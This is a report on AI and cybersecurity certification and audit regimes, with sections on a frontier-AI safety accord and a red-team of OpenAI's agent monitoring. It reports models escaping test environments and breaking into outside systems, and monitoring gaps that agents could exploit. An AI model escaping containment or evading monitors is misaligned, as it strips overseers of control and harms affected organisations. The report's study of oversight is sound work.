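The Pentagon had its own inspectors in contractors' plants, but no similar force to inspect their computer networks. Contractors that handled "controlled unclassified information", which is sensitive but not secret, had to follow a NIST standard with 110 security requirements. They assessed themselves and reported a score to the Pentagon.

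Audits and security incidents showed that this was not producing enough security, according to *CMMC*, a trade-press report by Alspach (2026). Eric Rockwell, who runs an assessment company, told Alspach that "everybody was falsely reporting a perfect score". "Everybody" is surely an exaggeration, and Rockwell has a commercial interest, since his company sells assessments. A wrong score could also be an honest mistake, because the 110 requirements break down into hundreds of separate points, and a small machine shop without a security specialist could easily misunderstand some of them.

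The department responded with the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC). Its current version has three levels, which SecurityWeek describes by the information a contractor handles. The table shows who was to check each level once the programme was fully in force.

| Level | Information the contractor handles | Who checks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Basic federal contract information | The contractor |
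| 2 | Controlled unclassified information | A third-party assessor for many contracts, otherwise the contractor |
| 3 | Critical controlled information that advanced attackers are likely to target | Government assessors |

According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), the department issued the final programme rule in October 2024. Phase I began on 10 November 2025 and required only self-assessments. On 10 November 2026, Phase II would have brought in third-party assessments for some contracts, and another phase would have followed a year later.

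### Too few assessors

On 13 July 2026 the department, by then calling itself the Department of War, suspended Phase II and all later phases. Officials had to remove third-party requirements from existing contracts and tenders, according to Troutman Pepper Locke's *Years in the Making, Suspended in a Day* (2026).

According to the trade association ACRA, the department pointed to a bottleneck, with more than 100,000 companies needing assessment and only about 100 accredited assessors. To assess 100,000 companies in three years, each assessor would have to complete about 333 assessments a year, or more than one every working day. The assessors are probably firms with several teams each, but the shortage of assessors would still be very large. *Pentagon Needs More CMMC Third-Party Assessors to Increase Compliance Rates* (Host, 2026) had reported in May that experts wanted thousands of assessors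 to shorten waits and reduce fees.

The other reason was cost. The Small Business Administration estimated that certification could cost a company up to about $593,800. If that figure includes preparation, some of it would pay for security measures that contractors already had to have. A company that finds the preparation expensive may not have been meeting its existing obligations.

The shortage of assessors will be hard to fix, because companies will not train them unless they are confident of having customers, and the department cannot enforce a deadline until there are enough assessors. Rockwell described building an assessment company as a "huge investment" that might not pay off if the department changes the programme. Suspending the requirement gave contractors some relief but made investing in assessors riskier.

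Some demand for certificates has survived the Phase 2 pause. MeriTalk's *DIB Organizations Continue CMMC Efforts Despite Phase 2 Pause* reports a survey by Redspin, a cybersecurity firm, in which most respondents either held a Level 2 certificate or were still working towards one. Because the result combines these two groups, it does not show how many were certified.

The department gave a task force 60 days to review the programme. By September it had received more than 1,100 responses from industry, and over half supported the pause, according to SC Media's *Pentagon weighs CMMC reforms after industry feedback* (2026). That support is not surprising, since many respondents would have had to pay for the assessments. Kirsten Davies, the department's chief information officer, wanted the programme to rely less on assessments at a single point in time. By late October the task force had outlined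 several short- and medium-term steps, according to Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026).

In the meantime, the department has gone back to self-assessment, backed by some government-led checks. Contractors must still meet the 110 requirements, and one that misrepresents its compliance risks prosecution under the False Claims Act (McGuireWoods, 2026). That risk gives contractors a reason to be careful about what they sign, but it does not help those that mistakenly believe they comply. *Contractors' CMMC Confidence Rises as Ability to Prove It Falls Behind* (Kovacs, August 2026) describes two surveys by security vendors in which contractors' confidence had grown faster than their ability to show evidence for it. The vendors may benefit from such worries, but we would expect this finding when nobody outside the company checks.

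Eight months after Phase I began, the department also asked industry which security requirements meaningfully reduce risk, according to Jenner & Block's *Department of War Suspends CMMC Phase II*. Contractors know what each requirement costs, but they seldom know which attacks it prevented. The department is better placed to find out, because contractors must report cyber incidents to it. It could compare the incidents at certified companies with those at similar companies that only assessed themselves, although it would have to account for the possibility that companies with better security may also detect more of their break-ins.

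## AI certificates and mandatory AI audits already in use

Certification of AI companies has also begun before anyone has good evidence about which requirements reduce risk. In December 2023, ISO and its electrical counterpart, the IEC, published ISO/IEC 42001, the first international standard with requirements for an AI management system. This is in effect a quality system for the AI that an organisation builds or uses. A company can be certified whether it trains models, sells software that contains them, or only uses AI made by others in its office.

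### ISO 9001 with 38 controls

*Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (Dhiman, 2026) reports that ISO/IEC 42001 has the same clause structure as ISO 9001 and the same cycle of planning, acting, checking and correcting. Certificates typically run on the same three-year schedule. The main addition in ISO/IEC 42001 is an annex of 38 controls under nine objectives, on matters such as who is responsible for an AI system, where its training data came from, how the organisation tests it before release, and what it tells users. The organisation must also assess the risks of its AI and, where a system could seriously affect people, the possible effects.

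A company does not have to adopt all 38 controls. It lists the ones it applies in a document called the Statement of Applicability, and it must justify each one it leaves out.

Many of the controls require the company to define and document something but let it decide the content. For testing, the company must decide how to check a system and what counts as passing. The standard sets no minimum accuracy or limit on how differently a system may treat men and women. A bolt maker's customer supplies such figures, but few buyers of AI systems can, so the company often chooses its own pass mark.

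Suppose a company sells software that ranks job applicants. The auditor asks for a list of the company's AI systems, picks the ranking model and checks its records. These should include an assessment of how unfair rankings could affect applicants, the source of the training data, a test plan, the test results for the version now on sale, and the name of whoever approved that version. If the company changed the model in March but its latest test results are from January, the auditor records a nonconformity. But the auditor does not have to run the model. If the software ranks older applicants far too low and the test plan covers only overall accuracy, the auditor may find the records complete and miss the problem.

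### Who holds a certificate, and for what

Auditdata (2026), a Danish company that supplies hearing clinics, holds an AI certificate whose scope is the company's use of AI in software development, product improvement, consulting and internal work. The certificate cites version 02 of the company's Statement of Applicability, so a customer who wants to know which controls apply has to obtain that document. The certificate also "does not authorize the labeling of products, processes and services", so a clinic cannot treat the company's products as certified AI.

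The Italian arm of EY, the accounting and consulting firm, obtained a certificate in October 2025 that covers auditing accounts and several kinds of consulting, according to its certifier, Certiquality (2025). The certificate held by Amazon's cloud business, AWS, is closer to what customers might imagine, because it covers four named AI services, including Amazon Bedrock, through which customers use models from several developers. AWS reports that it passed its first surveillance audit in November 2025 with no findings. This is some evidence that AWS keeps its procedures in order, but it doesn't show that any particular model on Bedrock is accurate or hard to misuse, and AWS can add models between audits. Anthropic, a frontier developer, announced its own certificate in January 2025, and the same caution applies to its models.

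The number of ISO/IEC 42001 certificates is hard to establish. ISO's yearly survey covered the standard for the first time in its 2025 edition, which counts accredited certificates valid at the end of that year. Global ACI's *ISO Survey 2025*, an announcement of the results, gives 1,611,729 certificates for ISO 9001 but no figure for ISO/IEC 42001. The best recent number comes from a press release, LiveNews.co.nz's *Among the Giants* (2026), in which the Malaysian technology company Aventra Group describes itself as one of fewer than 400 certified organisations worldwide. It gives no source, and a newly certified company has a reason to understate the number. However, the certifier BSI (2026), which presumably has an interest in reporting high demand, also wrote in April that only a small number of organisations had certified. If 400 is roughly right, there are about 4,000 ISO 9001 certificates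 for every organisation certified to ISO/IEC 42001.

Aventra's announcement shows more clearly why companies want the certificate. In it, Aventra tells customers that they can "entirely bypass" the months they would otherwise spend reviewing a supplier's software. Suppliers once wanted BS 5750 for much the same reason. But customers doing their own review might have tried the software on their own data, and the certification audit does not replace that test.

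### Certifiers needed rules too

The first companies obtained certificates before ISO had finished its rules for certifiers. Those rules, ISO/IEC 42006, came out in July 2025, about 19 months after the standard they support and eight months after AWS announced its certificate. AWS describes its certificate as accredited, so an accreditation body must have judged the certifier by other criteria.

ISO/IEC 42006 adds requirements to ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for certifiers of management systems. ISO explains that auditors need specialised knowledge to judge how a company handles data quality, transparency and other difficulties of AI. Accreditation bodies can use ISO/IEC 42006 as their criteria when they assess a certifier (iTeh Standards, 2025). British software firms waited much longer for TickIT, the scheme that gave them auditors who understood computing.

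Within months, BSI became the first certifier that UKAS accredited for ISO/IEC 42001, as ITWeb's *BSI becomes first certification body accredited by UKAS, RvA* (2025) reported in November. BSI also held Dutch accreditation, and it added American accreditation in March 2026. A buyer can now ask whether a certifier's auditors have met a common standard of competence, but even a more knowledgeable auditor is still auditing the company's management.

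### The European Union's route to market

The EU AI Act regulates AI systems according to what people use them for. Its strictest requirements, apart from bans, apply to "high-risk" systems, including many used in hiring, education, credit and biometrics. Before selling such a system, a provider must carry out a conformity assessment to show that the system meets the Act's requirements. These include requirements for accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity, data quality, logging, instructions for users and human oversight.

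Under Article 17, the provider also needs a quality system with written procedures for design, testing, data management, incident reporting and monitoring after sale. The Act requires more than ISO/IEC 42001 does, because the procedures must make a particular AI system comply with the law.

The table shows who does the assessment under the Act. EU negotiators agreed in May 2026 to postpone the high-risk requirements, most of which were due to apply that August. The dates are the amended ones from Dhiman.

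| High-risk system | Who assesses it before sale | Requirements apply from |
|---|---|---|
| Biometric systems, including emotion recognition | The provider, if it has fully applied harmonised standards; otherwise a notified body | 2 December 2027 |
| Other listed uses, such as hiring and credit scoring | The provider | 2 December 2027 |
| AI that is a safety component of a product under existing EU law, such as a medical device | Whoever that product's law requires, often a notified body | 2 August 2028 |

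A provider that assesses its own system checks its quality system against Article 17 and its technical documents against the Act's requirements. It then signs a declaration of conformity and applies the CE mark. No outsider has to review the system first, although national authorities can investigate later. Most of the listed uses follow this route, so a company that sells applicant-ranking software in Europe will usually assess the software itself.

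Where the Act requires a notified body, that body examines both the quality system and the technical documentation. It can ask for further tests, run them itself if it is not satisfied, and in some circumstances get access to the trained model. This process examines the product much more closely than a management-system audit does. But the provider usually chooses and pays the notified body, as the maker of the faulty breast implants did.

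Harmonised standards are supposed to turn the Act's general language into testable specifications. Once the EU publishes a reference to one in its Official Journal, a system that meets the standard is presumed to satisfy the legal requirements the standard covers. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate does not give a system this presumption. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC have been writing the harmonised standards but missed their original 2025 deadline. They are also drafting their own standard for the Article 17 quality system.

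The delay in harmonised standards affects providers differently. Without those standards, a provider of biometric systems cannot assess itself and must use a notified body, which has no agreed specification to work from. The maker of a hiring tool can still assess itself, but must decide on its own what the Act means by an "appropriate" level of accuracy. Postponing the requirements gives the standards bodies more time, but leaves people affected by these systems without the protections until at least December 2027.

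### Certifying a machine that reads faces

*Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems* (Autischer, Waxnegger and Kowald, 2026) examines what a provider would learn by assessing its own system, using software that recognises emotions in faces as the test case. The software came from RIOT, an art installation in which a webcam is pointed at the viewer and a film changes according to whether the viewer looks calm, angry, afraid or surprised.

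Because the European standards were unfinished, Autischer and colleagues used an assessment catalogue from Fraunhofer, a German research organisation. The catalogue works like a long questionnaire, and the assessor must support each answer with evidence. It covers fairness, reliability, transparency, human control, security and data protection. Autischer and colleagues first judged how much harm a failure in each area could do, then examined two of the medium-risk areas, fairness and reliability. They left out other medium-risk areas for lack of time, but a real provider would have to examine those too.

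They had applied the catalogue to the installation before and found several failures. But nobody maintained the original software any more, so they could not fix it. For the new attempt they rebuilt, tested and improved the model, and went through the catalogue's questions on fairness and reliability again.

| | Rebuilt original | Improved version |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 53.9% | 68.2% |
| Average confidence | About 27% | 78.7% |
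| Entropy of the predictions | 1.38 | 0.53 |
| Accuracy by sex, race and age | No data | 46% for people aged 70 or over, at least 62% for the other groups reported |

The original's documents reported accuracy, which looked tolerable because guessing among four emotions would be right about 25% of the time. They did not cover how the model divided its confidence among the four emotions for each face, which testing showed was almost evenly. An even split would give each emotion 25%, and the model gave its top answer only about 27%. Entropy, which measures how evenly the confidence is spread, was 1.38, and the maximum for four options is the natural logarithm of 4, about 1.39.

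Autischer and colleagues conclude that the original was undependable and that checking documents alone can miss such problems. The second conclusion is well supported, but the first is less certain because a model can be right 54% of the time even if its confidence scores are very low. The original's training rewarded it for ranking the emotions correctly, regardless of how large its scores were, so those scores may never have been meaningful as probabilities.

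The improved model may instead be overconfident. If its accuracy and confidence were measured on the same images, it is right 68% of the time but 79% confident on average. An overconfident model can be worse than a hesitant one if people use its confidence to decide when to check its answers. The model passed, and Autischer and colleagues count its higher confidence as an improvement in reliability.

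Part of the rise in accuracy may also come from the test images, because the improved model used a dataset with an additional source of faces.

The fairness results depended heavily on who chose the pass marks. The original datasets did not record anyone's sex, race or age, which made fairness impossible to test, so Autischer and colleagues added these labels using software that estimates them from the photographs. They accepted a gap of nearly 8 percentage points between the racial groups with the highest and lowest accuracy. For people aged 70 or over, accuracy was 46%, well below the 60% they required overall. They could not find more training images of older people, and reasoned that this group was not the installation's main audience. This is reasonable for an art project, and they say that other uses would need a fix before certification. But an independent assessor would probably have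 questioned their summary, which describes the gaps as acceptable in every category tested.

The exercise clearly improved the product. To answer the catalogue's questions, the product's developers collected data they did not have, ran new tests, and recorded the results as they went. For most certificates in this history, we cannot say with confidence that certification improved the product.

However, the result has very little legal effect, because the catalogue is not a harmonised standard and completing it is not the procedure the Act requires. Emotion recognition is on the biometric list, so the developers could not assess the system themselves without harmonised standards. They would also need a quality system, full technical documentation and a plan for monitoring the system after sale. Before doing any of this, they would have to check that the intended use was legal, because the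 EU has banned emotion recognition at work and in education since February 2025, except for medical or safety purposes.

### New York's bias audits

New York City was much quicker to make audits compulsory, passing Local Law 144 in 2021 and enforcing it from July 2023. As *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (Faveri, Shank and colleagues, 2025) summarises the rule, employers may not use an automated tool for employment decisions unless it has had an independent bias audit within the past year. They must also publish a summary of the results and tell applicants that they use such a tool.

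The audit is narrow but easy to understand. For each sex and each racial or ethnic group, the auditor calculates the share of applicants the tool selects, then divides it by the share for the most-selected group to get an impact ratio. Suppose a tool selects 200 of 500 men and 150 of 500 women. The selection rates are 40% and 30%, so the impact ratio for women is 0.75. American employment lawyers often treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign. Local Law 144 does not ban tools with low ratios, although other anti-discrimination laws still apply. It relies on the publication of audit results to put pressure on employers.

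Unlike an ISO/IEC 42001 audit, this audit quantifies what a system does. It does not cover age or disability, or whether applicants who score well go on to perform well in the job.

For the 2024 study Null Compliance, by Wright and colleagues, 155 student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers for the required documents and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. About 95% of the employers had no audit report that the students could find, but the study does not show how many of them broke the law. Some might not use such a tool. Others might use one but give human judgement enough weight to stay outside the law, because the city's rules cover a tool only if its output is the sole factor in a decision, outweighs every other factor, or overrides other conclusions. Others might have posted a report where the students could not find it, or might have ignored the law.

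These cases look the same from outside. The 18 reports would mean 45% compliance if 40 of the 391 employers used a tool that the law covered, but only 9% if 200 did. Nobody outside the companies knew how many did, because employers decided for themselves whether the law applied to them and did not have to disclose their decision.

The same discretion makes the published audits hard to interpret. Nearly all of them reported impact ratios above 0.8, which might mean that hiring tools are mostly fair by this measure. But an employer whose audit came out badly could stop using the tool, change how much weight it gave the score, or not publish the report. This is the selection effect again, and it could make the published audits look too reassuring as a group even if each one is honest.

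A later review by the New York State Comptroller, published in December 2025, found that the city department enforcing the law depended mainly on complaints and had received hardly any, unsurprisingly, since rejected applicants seldom know whether software was involved. When the department checked 32 companies itself, it found one case of non-compliance. The comptroller's auditors examined the same companies and identified at least 17 potential cases. The auditors faced the same uncertainty about which tools the law covered, so these cases are unconfirmed, but the difference still suggests that the department had not checked very carefully.

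The New York law therefore failed at an earlier point than the audits in Gujarat did. The state of Gujarat knew which plants needed an audit but received false readings, whereas nobody in New York had a list of the employers that needed one. A public register in which every large employer had to state whether it used a covered tool would have cost little, and an employer's silence would then have been evidence of noncompliance.

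### A trial of third-party assurance

Kim and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University have tested a broader voluntary method. An outside assurer interviews everyone from the executives who ordered an AI system to the people who use it, and collects data, code and test results. The assurer then grades each stage of the work, from the original idea to monitoring after launch, on a four-step scale from "lagging" to "industry-leading". Each stage gets one set of grades for how people did the work and another for the results.

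The team tried the method on two systems. The first was a private firm's tool for tagging business documents, which the firm had already abandoned. The team interviewed four employees and learned that managers had pushed for the tool largely to show that they were doing something with AI, despite little evidence that it would work. A designer described it as "building something that no one was asking for". The second was a public agency's tool for allocating housing assistance, which was still in testing. One of the seven people interviewed there, a future user, could not find out how the model would affect people in need of housing. Three teams had worked on that tool in turn, and some knowledge was lost when people left.

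These findings are useful, and testing the tagging model's accuracy would not have revealed that its users did not want it. But all the findings came from interviews. The team did not collect the systems' data, performance results or documentation, so it never tested the half of the method that concerns outcomes. It describes its evidence as exploratory, which is fair because it examined two systems after most of the decisions had been made.

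Six experts in AI assurance and governance also gave their opinions after a ten-minute presentation. They mostly thought the method was sound and usable, though one considered it less suitable for general-purpose AI. Another could not "fathom" any organisation they had worked with submitting to third-party assurance. Some caution about the favourable opinions is sensible because the team found the experts through its own contacts and their referrals, and part of the funding came from a centre sponsored by PwC, which sells assurance services.

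### Managers first, or models first?

The tagging tool is a good argument for auditing management systems first. It failed because of a decision that executives made before anyone had trained a model, and an auditor who had asked for the business case might have stopped it at little expense. A company also cannot test its AI systems until it knows which ones it has, and the emotion-recognition developers could not measure fairness until they had records of whose faces were in the data. One management audit can cover dozens of AI systems and remain useful after the company replaces a model. These audits can also begin now, whereas the European standards bodies have been slow to agree on what an AI system should have to achieve.

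Testing AI systems directly can reveal faults that an audit against ISO/IEC 42001 could miss. In the emotion-recognition project, the model's poor accuracy for older people appeared only when somebody ran it on photographs of them. A company can satisfy the standard with a test plan that doesn't compare accuracy across age groups. Some auditors would surely notice the gap, but they would be relying on personal judgement, since the standard does not say which groups to test or how large a difference is too large.

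Testing has limits too. An employer could publish an excellent impact ratio for a tool that ranks applicants almost at random, because random selection picks people from every group at about the same rate. A result also applies only to the version tested and the people in the sample.

The two approaches are therefore complementary, but companies are more likely to pay for a management certificate than for testing. They can already buy a certificate that customers recognise, while most uses of AI have no agreed test. If customers accept Aventra's invitation to skip their own reviews, certification could reduce testing. Nobody can yet measure whether this is happening, because ISO/IEC 42001 is too new for the before-and-after studies that researchers carried out on ISO 9001.

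A single certificate could cover both the company and its product, as BSI's old Kitemark did. For hiring software, such a certificate would require agreed tests of whether the software's rankings predict performance at work and whether it treats groups fairly, with results for each version on sale. New York has a formula for part of the fairness test, but neither ISO/IEC 42001 nor Local Law 144 requires testing whether rankings predict performance.

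## Outside auditors for frontier developers, and who would oversee them

Six large AI companies have promised something broader than a management certificate: an outside check on whether their safety controls work. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the companies' executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which uses the administration's new name for AI. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*, list the signatories as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI. (xAI is now part of SpaceX, so later statements name SpaceX instead.)

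### Four layers of control

*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of controls and audits in the two-page accord. In the first, a company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and after release. It looks for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and tries to stop models from hacking into systems or using them in unintended ways. In the second, an internal team checks that this monitoring works and that somebody fixes the problems it finds. In the third, an independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the controls. In the fourth, an independent committee of the company's board receives reports from all of these people and makes sure the company acts on them.

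The clause on hacking followed several disclosures by AI developers. Anthropic had reported four cases in which its Claude models reached the internet from test environments and got into other organisations' systems without permission. OpenAI and Meta had also disclosed incidents in which models reached beyond their test environments. The companies reported these cases themselves, so outsiders could not tell whether there had been others. An auditor with access to the test logs could look for unreported cases.

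The accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the companies met the administration's AI task force. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists what they agreed to. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and "aim" to hold a meeting of the board committee. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

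A company can hire its auditor a month before it has standards to audit against, which is a rather strange order. Starting early is sensible in one respect, because an experienced auditor could warn the company that a draft standard is too vague to check. But an auditor that helps write the standards will later be judging its own work, which ISO's rules forbid certifiers to do.

The description of the auditor's job also changed between September and December. Under the accord, the auditor assesses whether the company's controls work. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the White House now expects the internal team and the external auditor "to monitor model safety". Taken literally, that is a much larger job, because somebody would have to keep testing the models instead of reviewing the controls from time to time. The phrase may just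 be loose wording in a press statement, but the auditors will need to know which job they are taking on.

### What the companies can decide for themselves

The accord does not specify who is qualified to audit, what counts as independence, or how to handle conflicts of interest. Desai (2026) argues in *Schellman CEO* that two developers could therefore keep the same promise with assessments of very different quality. One developer might hire a firm that had helped design its controls, or agree a scope that left out its largest risks. Its customers could easily mistake a favourable report on a few controls for an endorsement of the whole system.

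Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the US communications regulator, makes a similar complaint in *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough* (2026). His main objection is that the companies remain free to define the scope and scale of their own oversight.

The accord also doesn't require anyone to publish the results. The external auditor reports to a committee of the company's own board, so customers and the government may learn only that an audit took place. The accord sets no penalties, and Trump told reporters that it was morally binding and that AI firms should police themselves, according to Mascellino. A company that publicly promised an audit and never arranged one might still face a claim under American consumer protection law that it had deceived its customers, but a promise this vague is hard to break.

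Some of the loudest calls for stricter rules come from auditors. Desai is chief executive of Schellman, which sells accredited AI assurance, as her article discloses. The second critic is Patrick Sullivan of A-LIGN, another audit firm. Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026) presents his case that a credible market protects auditors who do the work properly from "being undercut by those who don't". Both firms would benefit from rules that kept out cheaper or less qualified competitors.

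Their diagnosis is still convincing, because lenient assessors also seem to have had an advantage in computer security evaluation and in Gujarat. Desai's proposed remedies are minimum qualifications, transparent methods, disclosure of conflicts and independent quality reviews. These would all help, but a developer could still choose and pay its own auditor.

In the accord's defence, six rivals were unlikely to agree on a detailed audit code in one meeting. They also promised to meet regularly to develop standards, and the administration is considering whether to turn the agreement into law, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. Leaving the procedures to the companies has a precedent in MIL-Q-9858A, the Pentagon's old quality specification, which let contractors write their own. But that specification also let a government representative reject the whole programme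 if it did not work, a power no official has under the accord.

### Four levels of assurance

An external audit can mean a week of tests through a public interface or a year inside the company. *Frontier AI Auditing* (January 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels to distinguish such audits, based mainly on how much the auditor can see and how far it has to trust the company. The paper's lead author, Miles Brundage, used to work at OpenAI and founded AVERI, a non-profit that promotes frontier AI audits but does not plan to carry them out.

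| Level | What the audit involves | What a reader can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A time-limited audit of particular AI systems, with limited access and heavy reliance on the company's information | The systems did acceptably in the auditor's tests, provided that the company was honest |
| 2 | More non-public information, less reliance on the company's statements, and an examination of the company as a whole | The auditor checked the main claims against evidence, though a determined company might still have deceived it |
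| 3 | A step towards continuous verification, with stronger protection against deception | The conclusions do not depend much on the company's good faith, and are less likely to be out of date |
| 4 | Continuous verification designed to rule out significant deception | Even a rival government could rely on the result, for example under a treaty |

A developer might claim to monitor every AI agent working inside the company. For a Level 1 audit, the auditor might take the company's list of agents, pick a few, and test whether the monitoring system notices when they misbehave. At Level 2, the auditor would also question whether the list is complete. It could interview engineers and compare the list with the company's data centre records. If the chips ran for 10 million hours and the monitored jobs account for only 7 million, the auditor should ask what the chips were running for the other 3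 million.

TÜV Rheinland's auditors never made the equivalent comparison at PIP. Comparing records is useful because a company that hides some of its activity has to make several sets of records agree. But a company that controls all the records can still falsify them, so at the highest levels the auditor would need its own source of information, perhaps equipment in the data centre that the company cannot alter.

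*Frontier AI Auditing* recommends Level 1 as a baseline for frontier AI and Level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. Level 1 is roughly the best current practice. No developer could buy a Level 4 audit today, because the top levels depend on tools and methods that do not exist yet.

Deeper access also creates a security risk, because an auditor who can read a developer's training code and security plans becomes a target for anyone who wants to steal them. Developers therefore have a legitimate reason to limit what outsiders see, but the same limits would also help a developer with something to hide. Auditors can get deeper access with less risk of theft by working on the company's premises and machines, so that no files leave the building. But the company then controls the auditor's equipment, which is a minor problem at Level 1 and a serious one at Level 4.

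The scale would fill one of the accord's largest gaps at little expense. If each company had to state the level of its audit, readers could see that a Level 1 audit at one developer was not the same as a Level 2 audit at another. But the levels describe how thorough an audit was, not how safe the company is, so a developer could fail a Level 2 audit badly and still truthfully advertise the level. Readers could mistake the level for a safety grade, a confusion that also arose with Windows 2000, whose "level 4" certificate sounded like a grade for security.

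### Three weeks with OpenAI's monitoring system

METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, has given a good example of what deeper access can reveal. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (2026) describes a three-week test of the system that OpenAI used to watch the AI agents working inside the company. Two researchers, from METR and from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had deep access to the system and attacked it to find its weaknesses.

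They found several ways an agent could avoid monitoring. They also found that OpenAI was not monitoring its reinforcement learning runs when the testing began. In these runs, a model practises tasks and receives rewards for success, so it may try many unexpected ways of getting the reward.

A conventional audit could miss this kind of gap in coverage. An auditor who sampled the monitoring system's records might have found every record complete, because the system produced no records for the runs it did not cover. New York City officials had a similar difficulty with hiring tools, because they could not check employers who were not on any list.

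METR published its findings on 22 October 2026, but they describe the system as it was on 21 July. OpenAI now monitors every reinforcement learning run and every evaluation of models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra, as it explains in *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026). The review probably contributed to this change, since it identified the gap. But OpenAI had other reasons to tighten its monitoring, since it had disclosed incidents in which its models got out of test environments.

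It was reasonable to give OpenAI three months between the test and the report to fix the gaps, because a list of ways to avoid a monitor is most dangerous while they still work. But customers and officials did not know about the gaps during that time. Security researchers have long dealt with the same problem by agreeing on a publication date in advance, which prevents a company from delaying indefinitely.

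The review is hard to place on the scale of assurance levels because the two researchers had better access than most outside evaluators get, but spent three weeks on one part of one company. The audit team at each F-35 contractor was at least seven times as large. The researchers may have been unusually good, or some of the gaps may have been easy to find once somebody looked, but in either case we should not assume that they found everything.

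The review produced a list of weaknesses rather than a certificate, so OpenAI did not risk losing a pass and the researchers had none to sell. METR has also declined payment from developers for its evaluations in the past, although it has accepted free access to models and computing credits. These conditions remove much of the pressure that Gujarat's auditors faced. However, METR still depends on developers for access, and a developer that disliked a report could refuse the next request.

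Voluntary reviews by small non-profits would also be hard to extend to every developer and every new model. Krywko observes in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that AI systems are evolving faster than the methods for evaluating them. A method that works on this year's agents may not work on next year's, so auditors need time for research as well as audits.

### Who would approve the auditors

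American and British proposals differ widely on who should be allowed to audit frontier developers. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026), Anthropic circulated a bill in Congress that would not require evaluators to be licensed. The government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Safety advocates considered this weaker than the main bill already before Congress. The bill would also override some state laws, although Anthropic said this wording was "not precise enough" and would change.

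There are good arguments against licensing auditors now. Few people can test a frontier model well, and some of them work for small organisations that might struggle to get official approval. The Pentagon's cybersecurity programme shows the risk of requiring assessments before there are enough assessors. Desai concedes that neither technical evaluators nor assurance professionals are automatically qualified to assess every part of an AI system. A licence based on today's accreditation rules might favour large audit firms over the researchers who found the gaps at OpenAI.

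The high threshold for blocking a model is harder to defend. Suppose an auditor reports that a developer's monitoring misses a fifth of its agents. That is a serious failing, but it would be hard to persuade a court that catastrophe was imminent. Unless other penalties applied, the developer could ignore the report. A company that expects to undergo these audits was also drafting the rules for them, which is awkward, though its knowledge of how frontier models are built is useful to legislators.

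California has considered two other designs. SB 1047 would have required developers of the largest models to hire an outside auditor every year from 2026. The auditor would have had access to unredacted material. The developer would have had to publish a redacted copy of the audit report and show the full version to the state's attorney general on request. The bill would also have made it illegal for auditors to knowingly misrepresent anything important. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024, mainly because it singled out large and expensive models regardless of how risky their uses were.

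An early version of SB 813, introduced in 2025, would have let the attorney general designate private bodies to certify AI systems. Developers with a certificate would have gained some protection from lawsuits over injuries and property damage. The attorney general could have withdrawn a designation if the certifier lost its independence from the AI industry, if its methods became obsolete, or if a system it had certified caused significant harm.

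The last condition would connect the certifier's business to what happens after the audit, which management-system certification rarely does. It would work best for common harms. If a certifier approves hiring tools that regularly make bad decisions, the evidence will build up quickly. But a careless certifier of frontier models might go years without a catastrophe because catastrophes are rare. The legal protection also gives developers a strong reason to look for the most lenient approved body.

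### Approving people, methods or firms

The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* considers three ways to raise the quality of assurance: certifying or registering the individuals who do the work, certifying the methods they use, and accrediting the firms that employ them. UKAS already accredits firms that certify management systems.

Registering individual auditors, certifying audit methods and accrediting audit firms each address a different weakness. Registration would let a professional body strike off a dishonest auditor, who could not then move to another firm. Certified methods would make results easier to compare, but someone would have to keep updating them as models changed. Accreditation covers things an individual auditor cannot control, such as how the firm handles conflicts of interest. It also requires agreed standards to assess the firm against, and many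 of those do not exist yet for AI.

The government decided that it was too early to impose any of the three. It planned to bring together interested organisations to start building an assurance profession, including a voluntary code of ethics, a description of the skills assurers need, and guidance on the information companies should give them. Professional certification could follow. The government also announced an £11 million fund for new assurance methods.

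This is a sensible way to address a shortage of skills, but it would do less about auditors who can find a problem and have a financial reason not to report it. The auditors in Gujarat had the skills to report accurately. A code of ethics might restrain some auditors, but only if somebody checks whether they follow it.

### Retesting every quarter

The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up that also arranges insurance for AI agents, have announced a joint private assurance scheme. Desai explains that it pairs a SOC 2 examination with certification to AIUC-1. In a SOC 2 examination, an accountant reports on how a service company controls matters such as the security of its customers' data. AIUC-1 is a standard for AI agents that includes technical testing and quarterly retests.

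Quarterly retesting is a large improvement on a three-year certificate but still leaves gaps. Suppose an agent's maker switches to a new underlying model every 110 days, about as often as major models appeared in the estimate that Gomez and colleagues cite. If the switch comes at a random point in the quarter, the new model will run for an average of 46 days before its first retest. If it comes the day after a test, the wait will be about three months, or more than four-fifths of the model's time in use. Testing whenever the model changes would close this gap, although the parties would have to agree how large a change should trigger a retest.

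The insurance side of AIUC's business could give it a reason to want accurate tests, because failures lead to claims and an insurer that prices agents badly will lose money. This incentive is weaker for extreme harms, because an insurance policy has a maximum payout and others bear the damage beyond it. The scheme covers agents that businesses sell or use and does not examine how a frontier developer trains its models.

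The table compares these arrangements on the points that the accord leaves open.

| Arrangement | Who approves the auditor | Who chooses and pays | What the auditor can see | What others can see |
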